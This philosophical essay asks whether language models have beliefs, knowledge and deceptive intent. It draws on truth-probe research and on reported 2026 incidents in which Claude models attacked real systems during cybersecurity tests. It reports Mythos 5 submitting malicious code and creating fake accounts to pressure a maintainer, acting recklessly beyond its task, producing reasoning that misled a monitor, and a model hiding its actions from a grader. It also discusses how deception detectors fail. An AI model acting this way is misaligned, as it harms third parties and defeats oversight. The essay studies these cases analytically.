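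*Social Priors* (2026) provides further evidence of coherence. The researchers trained a truth probe once, on Qwen3-32B, using affirmative and negated statements, and applied it unchanged to new statements in 15 models. The median area under the curve was 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The study also used models trained to accept one of several "worlds", each with its own claims. When the researchers negated the claims, the scores for the model's own world fell and those for the worlds it rejected rose, as they should if the probe tracks what the model treats as true. However, with a cut-off that let through only 1% of false statements, the probe typically recognised only half of the true ones.

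The evidence for uniformity is weaker. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions worked mainly when the model was recalling facts, and became much less reliable when it had to count several cities or do arithmetic with intermediate results. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and could improve how well probes transferred to other factual tasks. Perhaps a model represents a statement differently when judging it than when only reading it, but the instruction could also alter the activations for other reasons.

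Role-play allows a more direct comparison between a model's statements and what it seems to represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to score falsehoods that these people would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it had little effect on the model's representation of truth. The probe gave only somewhat higher scores to falsehoods that the character would have accepted than to ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

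The team also compared three kinds of further training. One used answers written in character. Another, Open Character Training, is a more thorough method that also teaches the model to describe itself as the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. The team then gave the model false claims as if it had made them, and checked whether it would defend them when challenged and rely on them in later reasoning. These are the results for Llama:

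| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. Even so, the character-trained model defended falsehoods about as often as the misaligned one did, although its truth score had risen less than half as much. Judging by behaviour, one would conclude that the two models had taken on their new beliefs to a similar degree, but the probe results contradict this.

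Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a convenient label and accept that their probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Interventions could help determine what the probes track. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues made models more truthful by shifting their activations along such a direction, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether similar shifts changed a model's answers about what was true. But affecting answers to "Is this true?" is a limited kind of use. The umbrella case requires a change in one mark to affect a practical decision that doesn't mention truth, and researchers have tested this much less thoroughly than accuracy.

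### What theories of belief require

Theories of belief differ on whether the probe or the behaviour matters more, and on the first premise of the argument from concepts, that believing something requires having the concepts it involves.

**Representationalism** is the view most favourable to that premise. Fodor and Dretske held that to believe that p is to have an internal state that represents p and has the right effects. Fodor thought such a state literally consists of concepts. This view requires evidence about internal states, but the evidence need not come from single units, because a pattern across many neurons could also represent a concept.

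Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether these states guide action reliably enough to be beliefs. They see instability as the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs, because if a small change of wording produces a different answer, it is unclear what the model believes. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs but says different things to please different users.

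Smolin and Wilder's study bears on both replies. Wording had little effect on the strongest model, so instability may be less of a problem than it was. The differences that arose from separate pieces of reasoning fit the idea that some beliefs belong to a conversation. That idea also helps with an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be open to revision in light of evidence. A model's weights stop changing after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation.

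**Interpretationism**, which Daniel Dennett defended, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. On this view, someone who believes that a lighthouse stands on the headland has the concept of a lighthouse only because we attribute the concept along with the belief, so we don't have to find the concept first. Units are therefore irrelevant to whether the system has the belief, though they could help explain why the attribution works.

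Smolin and Wilder designed their study with this view in mind, and it provides the most direct evidence for belief on any of these theories. But the hospital calculator shows that successful prediction on a narrow task isn't enough for belief, so the view must also require some range. Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a system with real beliefs, so he could accept that the calculator is at the very simple end of the scale.

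Goldstein and Levinstein note that software agents now make and revise plans over many steps, behaviour that fits Dennett's approach well. But the agents' goals usually come from a user's prompt. If their apparent desires are only a mix of instructions and habits from training, the case that they have beliefs is weaker too, because interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together.

**Dispositionalism** also defines belief without reference to units. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever is going on in the brain. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is likewise disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to wince at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste. On this view, an alien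 with all these dispositions and an utterly different brain would have the same belief.

If belief requires concepts on this account, that is because the dispositions already include what a person with the concepts would do. Studying a model's units might help researchers predict its behavior in untested situations, but this would be only indirect evidence for the dispositions that make up the belief.

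Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions includes conscious experiences, which it is uncertain that any AI system has. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which requires only the dispositions concerning behaviour and thinking. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and often uses this information when answering other questions to which it is relevant. On this account, the Llama models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on in-character answers would hardly believe\* their characters' falsehoods, since the models defended only 14% of these falsehoods on average. The models that received Open Character Training are in-between cases, which Schwitzgebel's account allows for.

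Davidson set a stricter condition for belief than the first premise does. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a coin in their pocket, feels for it and finds nothing. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, they must realise that what they believed was false, so they need the concept of a belief that can be true or false.

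By Davidson's standard, a unit that responds to lighthouses is almost irrelevant to whether a model has beliefs. A unit that responds to mistaken beliefs would be more relevant, but it might be just as active when the model summarised *Othello*. Davidson would have looked instead at what the system says and does. For example, if a model says that a patient is healthy and then receives a test result showing that he is ill, it would need to distinguish "I was wrong about him" from "he has fallen ill since". Language models can easily write both sentences, so a good test would check whether their later answers differ in the right way, for instance about whether last month's advice to the patient was sound. Many philosophers reject Davidson's requirement because it seems to deny beliefs to dogs and babies, and a model that failed the test could still have beliefs on other accounts.

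Sceptics doubt that any of these tests detect belief. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If this argument works, units are irrelevant, because each is just another part of the predictor. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth in order to predict text. Whether it does depends on its internal states, so evidence from probes and units helps answer this kind of sceptic.

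Other critics think sceptics expect too much of belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that a model's odd failures show it has no real mental abilities. Some models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake was more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too, such as saying that Moses took two of each animal onto the Ark even when they know it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute states such as belief to models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They recommend more caution about attributing consciousness.

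In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Henry Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which depend little on how a system works inside, from "deep" concepts, which depend on such details. He calls belief a shallow concept. If he is right, describing a model as a next-word predictor does not rule out its having beliefs, just as describing people's neurons does not rule out theirs. Finding a unit in the model that responds to lighthouses would also do little to show that it has beliefs.

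Shanahan and colleagues have also suggested that chatbots are best understood as playing roles. Prompts changed what Llama said much more than they changed its truth scores, which seems to support this view. But Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role, and an actor who plays Aristotle still believes that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the probes track truth, the model has something like the actor's own opinion, which stays much the same when the role changes. But there may be no actor behind the role if the probes track only how often people write a sentence.

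## Judging what Claude knew when it entered real systems

In 2026, investigators had to decide whether a model believed its own words after four Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions had described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the real internet, and they treated what they found there as part of the exercise.

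*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examined the models' conduct. A model that thought the systems were simulated made a bad mistake, while one that believed they were real and unrelated to its task attacked strangers on purpose. The most troubling case was Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

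### Reasoning, behaviour and activations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September because the explanation had relied only on what Claude said it believed.

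To compare Mythos 5's reasoning with the evidence it had received, the investigators first showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize output from real systems, but something in its context led it to interpret that output differently during the incident.

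They also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and later it was close to zero. It rose to about 40% after the model's earlier context had been summarized for the second time. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

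When the model conceded some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It took the concession back in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, though it had received no new evidence.

To see what drove the behaviour, the team edited the transcript and ran the model again from that point. When they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the unsanctioned action in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When they edited the output to state outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way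 to do the same thing.

The evidence from inside the network came mainly from natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a paragraph of English. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's paragraph described something in the environment as real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

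Claude Opus 4.7 is easier to interpret. When asked at various points in its own incident, it said its target was a real company 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the share of runs in which it engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Its actions therefore depended on what it took to be allowed, as one would expect if it believed it had permission.

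### Recklessness without a verdict on belief

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning they tended to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found no attempt to conceal what the models had done, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

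Investigators can judge whether Mythos 5 was reckless without settling what it believed. In criminal law, someone acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a serious risk, and a driver who races through a village at night need not believe that anyone is on the road. Unlike Anthropic's definition, the legal one requires awareness of the risk. The 88% of answers that acknowledged possible effects suggest that Mythos 5 had this awareness when it chose its plan. However, those answers came from reruns in which somebody asked. Nobody asked during the incident, and a question can make a person consider a risk that had not occurred to them.

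The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident from July. AISI (2026) reports that during one of its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access for this test.

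Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This makes it harder to excuse the behaviour as an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

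AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because the models are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's own recreation of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in about a third of runs, and only when they described the environment as simulated in their reasoning.

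### From an active unit to a belief

Someone might sum up the internal evidence by saying that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real. This runs together four claims:

1. A unit for *real* was active.
2. The model represented its surroundings as real.
3. It believed that they were real.
4. It knew that they were real.

The easiest claim to establish is that a unit was active. Researchers need a reading of its activation and some reason for its label, and the label raises the same questions about content as CLIP's finance neuron did. Like a lighthouse unit, a unit for *real* could be just as active when the model decides its surroundings are not real. The template lens provides even less evidence, because a raised score for "perhaps" doesn't show what the model was unsure about.

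To represent its surroundings as real, the model has to apply the idea of being real to them. The autoencoder's paragraphs at least have the right form, since they describe a particular payment page or database as real. But when one of them reports that a "real" payment page had loaded, "real" may only mean that the page was not an error message. The autoencoder may also have added the word. If the activations encode that the page has a well-known company's address, an autoencoder trained on ordinary English might well add that the page is real.

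One useful check would be to apply the tool to a simulated setting and count how often it still produces "real". Another would be to change the activations so that the tool produces "simulated" instead, and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic reports neither check for the 19% figure, so the internal readings are evidence about whether the information was present, but not about whether Mythos 5 used it.

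In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a similar gap in the company's scores for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model. In 43% of the audited transcripts, a judge model decided that internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The connection the judge saw in the readings is a hypothesis about causes, and testing it would require an intervention.

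Belief requires a state that guides action in the right way. If Mythos 5 had believed all along that it was on the real internet, being told so should have made no difference, but it stopped the model from taking its original route. One could reply that the model did believe this all along, and that the statement only removed an excuse. Someone who finds a wallet may keep it while the owner is unknown and return it once told whose it is, even though they always believed it belonged to somebody.

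The opposite view, that Mythos 5 sincerely believed in the simulation and would have stopped otherwise, is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which signs of a real system changed what the model said but not what it did. But both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those signs raised the model's credence that its target was real from 2% to 20%, and that it would stop only above 50%. It would then start to mention the possibility but carry on, and it would stop if told flatly that the host was real, because that would push its credence past 50%. On this reading, Mythos 5 did not believe that the internet was real, but thought it possible and did not care enough, which is also recklessness in the legal sense.

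The threshold can't be the whole explanation. When the team inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When the same reminder appeared three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%. The reminder was equally true in both positions, so what the model had just been doing evidently had a large effect on whether it stopped. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case of belief. If a belief belongs to a network together with its current text, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest it sometimes does, Mythos 5 may have held different beliefs at different points in the same session.

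### What knowledge adds

Only a true belief can be knowledge. Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, so it could not have known that it was, whatever it thought. Opus 4.7 likewise didn't know that it had permission. In one exchange it put the probability that it had permission at 95%, but when the investigators asked who had granted it, Opus 4.7 conceded that nobody had.

A true belief is not knowledge if it is true by luck. Bertrand Russell gave the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right. They have a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it, but they don't know what time it is. Philosophers have proposed several conditions to exclude such cases. Alvin Goldman required the belief to come from a reliable process. Robert Nozick required it to be sensitive, meaning roughly that the person would not have held it if it had been false.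 Others require it to be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

Reliability is what someone would want to establish before concluding that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real. The 79% from the separate copies looks like evidence of it, but it covers only output from real systems. Let f be the share of simulated output that the copies would also call real. If real and simulated output are equally common, the chance that a piece the copies call real is real is

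0.79 / (0.79 + f)

This is about 89% if f is 10%, but only 57% if f is 60%. If f were 79%, the copies' judgement would carry no information. Showing them output from a good simulation would reveal f.

An internal research model involved in another of the incidents illustrates the problem of luck. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same false conclusion 75% of the time. Suppose one of the remaining replays ended with "this is real". That belief would be true, but it would be neither safe nor the product of a reliable process, because the same reasoning usually leads to the opposite answer.

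Nozick's condition matters most for the tests that followed. In the recreated incidents, a model that called its surroundings simulated was right. But Mythos 5 said the same thing on the real internet, so its belief that the tests were simulated, though true, was apparently not sensitive and by Nozick's standard not knowledge. The newer models may have had better grounds. A language model wrote the supposedly human messages in these tests, and Anthropic notes that they may have read that way. A model that inferred from such signs that it was in a simulation could have known it.

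Mythos 5 had a habit of assuming that it was in a simulation, and how reliable that habit was depends on which situations one counts. Many of its training environments were simulations. In about 0.025% of training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated, and it was right about the setting each time. The rule "when in doubt, assume a simulation" would have worked well in training but failed badly on the open internet. Reliabilists call this the generality problem, since any belief results from many processes, some broad and some narrow, that differ in reliability. For safety, the relevant situations are those in which a mistake would hurt someone, and the habit has a poor record in them.

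### Three kinds of definition of deception

In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) describes the fake accounts in AISI's test as severe dishonesty. Whether they were also an attempt to deceive depends on what deception requires.

On the traditional definition, which the philosopher James Mahon has examined in detail, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. The maintainer was supposed to think that several independent people, all invented by Mythos 5, wanted the code. But a deceiver can only intend to cause a belief in a target it thinks has beliefs. A player who bluffs a guard in a video game, believing that a computer controls it, doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a person was in fact controlling the guard, the player has misled that person unintentionally.

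The dispute about simulation therefore also matters for deception. In Anthropic's recreated tests, harmful actions included faking an identity and deceiving a person. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never stated that both were real. If this reasoning reflected its beliefs, Mythos 5 was not deceiving anyone on the traditional definition, at least where it took the people for bots, but it may have been if the reasoning was only an excuse.

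In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues restated the traditional conditions for deception in terms of causes and choices, so that they could apply to AI systems. Under their definition, a target believes a claim if it acts as it would if it learned the claim was true, and would act differently if it learned the claim was false. The claim must be false, and the deceiver must not believe it in the same sense.

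Under a counterfactual test of intention, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for it were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose a model gains 10 points if its code is accepted and loses 1 point for using fake accounts, and the maintainer accepts the code only if he believes that independent users want it. The model gets 9 points with the accounts and 0 without them. If the maintainer were certain to have that belief anyway, the model would do better without the accounts, getting 10 points instead of 9. By this test, then, the model that used the accounts intended to produce the belief.

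Whether Mythos 5 took the maintainer to be real matters much less under this definition. A scripted maintainer who reacts to apparent support would count as having the relevant belief, and a model that set out to produce that reaction would be deceiving him. Ward's definition is also easier to test, at least in a simulation where researchers can fix the outcome in advance. Its drawback is that it counts bluffing the guard in the video game as deception.

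Purely functional definitions of deception leave out the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. In a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues defined deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Biologists use a similar notion for fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, whose females copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Whatever the females think, their flashes count as deceptive because they mislead the males and because this effect explains why the females produce them.

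Mythos 5's written reasoning is a harder case for this approach. Anthropic later gave the transcript to one of its automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning misled the monitor, but that monitor played no part in the incident, and we can't tell from a single run whether the reasoning was there *because* it misleads monitors. To apply the functional definition, we need evidence about that history, for example that training rewarded reasoning that got past a monitor.

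Anthropic's own diagnosis was biased reasoning, which resembles self-deception in people. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that people can deceive themselves without intending to, which avoids the puzzle of how anyone could deliberately make themselves believe what they know to be false. A parent who wants to think that their son is innocent may dwell on the evidence in his favour, find fault with the rest and end up sincerely wrong. Mythos 5's treatment of its evidence fits this pattern fairly well, with its task biasing it as the wish biases the parent. Because this kind of error can be sincere, the investigators could find bias without finding a lie.

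### Whether a deceiver needs the concept of belief

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intends somebody to *believe* something. Taken literally, this requires the deceiver to have the concept of belief, because nobody can intend something they can't think about. This is narrower than Davidson's claim that every believer needs the concept. A dog may believe there is a bone under the hedge without being able to intend another dog to believe otherwise.

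Small children are a hard case for this requirement. A three-year-old with chocolate round her mouth says she didn't eat the cake. Most children her age fail the standard tests of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs. Children usually pass these tests at about four. She may only want to avoid being scolded, having learned that "no" sometimes works. On a strict reading of the requirement, she isn't yet deceiving her father, although most parents would say she is trying to.

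A looser reading would count her as a deceiver if she aims at something that functions as a false belief, such as her father looking for the culprit elsewhere. Ward's definition allows this because it defines what the target believes by what the target would do. The deceiver's choices must depend on the target's state, but the deceiver needn't think of that state as a belief. The functional definitions don't require the deceiver to have any concepts.

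The difference is testable because an agent with the concept of belief should adjust to what its target has seen. If the maintainer had already found out that the accounts were fake, more messages from them would be pointless, and a model that understood this would try something else or give up. A model that had only learned that extra accounts tend to get code accepted might keep creating them.

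In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested how language models handle talk about belief and knowledge. They collected 1,000 statements, half true and half altered to be false, and turned them into 13,000 questions. In one task a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't tell. The 15 models confirmed a user's true beliefs 92.1% of the time and false ones only 54.4% of the time. They confirmed a third person's false beliefs 80.7% of the time.

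They also found that the models did not firmly grasp that knowledge requires truth. If James knows that the bridge is closed, it is closed, but if he only believes it, it may be open. A model that doesn't distinguish knowledge from belief will struggle with the question this case raises, even when it is asked about other people.

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models. The newer models scored 95% on a third person's false beliefs, and the older ones scored 79%. The gap was smaller on the user's own false beliefs, where the newer models scored 62.6% and the older ones 52.5%. GPT-4o scored 64.4% on the user's false beliefs and DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored only 14.4%, although both did well when the user's belief was true. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what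 the models of late 2026 can do.

A system without a concept of false belief should not score 95% when the believer is called James or Mary. The failures with "I believe" probably have another cause. Developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so a model may explain that knuckle-cracking is harmless instead of answering the question it received. The results are therefore weak evidence that these models lacked the concept. They do show that a model can have an ability and fail to apply it to the person it is talking to, who is also the person it would most often be in a position to deceive.

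### Reading deception from internal features

Because deception depends on what the deceiver believes and intends, researchers have hoped to detect it inside the network. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using examples in which the model followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

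These results are impressive, but a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem when deception is rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses. Among 1,000 responses, it will raise on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. Investigators could still use the probe to choose responses for a closer look, but an alarm alone would not be enough to conclude that a model had been deceptive.

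Performance also depends on the kind of lie. Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models in *Liars' Bench*. Existing detectors systematically missed some types of lie, particularly where a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when one would most want to examine the model's internals.

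A feature labelled as deception can be active when a model is honest and inactive when it lies. Templeton and colleagues warned that such a feature may represent the topic of lying rather than the act. If so, it could be very active while a model accurately summarises a crime novel. A model can also lie without saying anything about deception, for example by answering "yes" when someone asks whether the tests passed, even though they failed. In 2025, Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues had models play a game that rewarded lying about their role, and found that sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception were rarely active when the models lied. Steering more than 100 such features did not prevent the lies.

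A probe trained on instructed lies has a related weakness, since it might detect the request for dishonesty rather than the lie. To tell these apart, researchers can compare lies and honest answers, both in conversations about lying and in conversations about something dull like delivery dates. A probe that detects the topic would flag honest answers about lying and miss lies about delivery dates, while one that detects lying itself would do the reverse.

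Even for this comparison, someone has to decide which responses are lies. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in late 2025 that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector properly, because it is hard to establish what a model believed and intended in a given case. A false statement may be a mistake, and a model that plays a liar at a user's request may not be deceiving anyone. Truth probes can help by indicating whether the model represents its own statement as false, but they would give similar readings for a lie and a line of dialogue in a play, so they would not show whether the model intended to deceive.

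This difficulty arose in the 2026 assessment. Anthropic searched the autoencoder's paragraphs for signs that Mythos 5 was rationalising when it told investigators that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. It found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%, and in 10 of 210 answers from the internal research model. For the research model, the team also checked answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation.

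That comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate. If all 210 answers were rationalisations, the method missed 95% of them, and if only the ten were, it missed none. Anthropic also points out that some of the signs may be harmless, since a paragraph that describes the model as "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate description of text that argues for continuing.

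A reading of a model's internal state would be stronger evidence if it identified whom the model wanted to mislead and why. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a possible example from the training of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model reasoned internally about how to disguise its actions from the grader and left this out of its written notes. This reading identifies the grader as the target and avoiding detection as the aim, while a feature labelled "deception" specifies neither. Researchers could test the reading by removing the internal state and checking whether the model stopped disguising its actions.
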